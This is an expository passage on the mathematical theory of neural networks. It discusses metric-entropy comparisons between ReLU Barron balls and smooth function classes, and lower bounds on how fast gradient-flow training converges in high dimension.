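In *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*, Mao and Xu (2026) count bits rather than parameters. The number of parameters can be misleading because the formula θ₁cos(θ₂cos(⌊θ₃x⌋)), where ⌊ ⌋ rounds down to a whole number, has only three parameters but can come arbitrarily close to every continuous function on [0, 1]. Those parameters may need enormous precision, however. Mao and Xu therefore use metric entropy, the smallest worst-case error achievable when each function in a class is described with N bits.

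The metric entropy of the ReLU^s norm ball is of order N^(−1/2−(2s+1)/(2d)), and two-layer networks with rounded parameters achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor. For a ball of functions with r square-integrable derivatives, the metric entropy is of order N^(−r/d), which ordinary polynomials achieve, also up to a logarithmic factor. The two rates are equal when r = d/2 + s + 1/2, so with 99 inputs the ReLU ball (s = 1) is about as small, in bits, as a ball of functions with 51 derivatives. Mao and Xu conclude that the dimension-free rate comes from the smallness of the class and does not show that networks are a superior method.

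This is right about the rate, but networks still have an advantage on the Barron ball. Li, Liu and Shi cite an embedding theorem that places all functions with r = d/2 + s + 1/2 square-integrable derivatives in the ReLU^s Barron space. The Barron ball thus contains a ball of these smooth functions. It also contains single ReLU neurons, which have a kink, yet its entropy shrinks at the same rate as the smooth ball's. Polynomials of a given degree are a fixed basis, so on the larger Barron ball they reach at best n^(−(2s+1)/(2d)), the slow column in the table.

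### Can training find the network?

The learning guarantee assumes that training reaches the minimum of the penalised error, but Na and Yang show that training time can be exponential in the dimension d for some smooth targets. They study gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, for networks in averaged form with a Lipschitz activation function. For every whole number r below d/2, there is a target with r continuous derivatives for which the squared error cannot shrink faster than t^(−4r/(d−2r)) with training time t. The result holds for any width and any number of data points.

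1. Some targets with r derivatives are hard for Barron functions to approximate. As κ grows, the distance from the target to the functions of norm at most κ does not shrink faster than κ^(−2r/(d−2r)).
2. Under gradient flow the parameters can move only as far as the falling loss allows. Their mean square grows at most in proportion to t, and it bounds the Barron norm of the network up to a constant.
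3. At time t the network therefore has a norm of at most about t, and squaring the distance in the first step gives the result.

With 100 inputs and r = 1, the exponent is about 0.04, and cutting the error tenfold can take 10²⁴ times as long.

These targets all have infinite Barron norm, since a function with norm κ is at distance zero from the ball of radius κ, so the theorem doesn't show that training is slow for members of the space. Wu's lecture notes indicate that it can be, using the same waves that fixed kernels approximate poorly. The gradient of the squared error depends on the target only through inner products between the target and the derivatives of the network's output. For orthogonal targets, the squares of these inner products have a bounded sum. With 9 × 10⁵⁸ waves, the inner product for a typical wave is smaller than 10⁻²⁹ times the size of the derivative, while ordinary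 double-precision arithmetic has a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶. Gradient descent therefore follows practically the same path for almost all of these targets, at least until it happens to reach parameters for which the network already resembles the right wave. But each wave has a norm below 400,000, so the minimiser of the penalised error can learn it from a number of examples that grows only polynomially with d.
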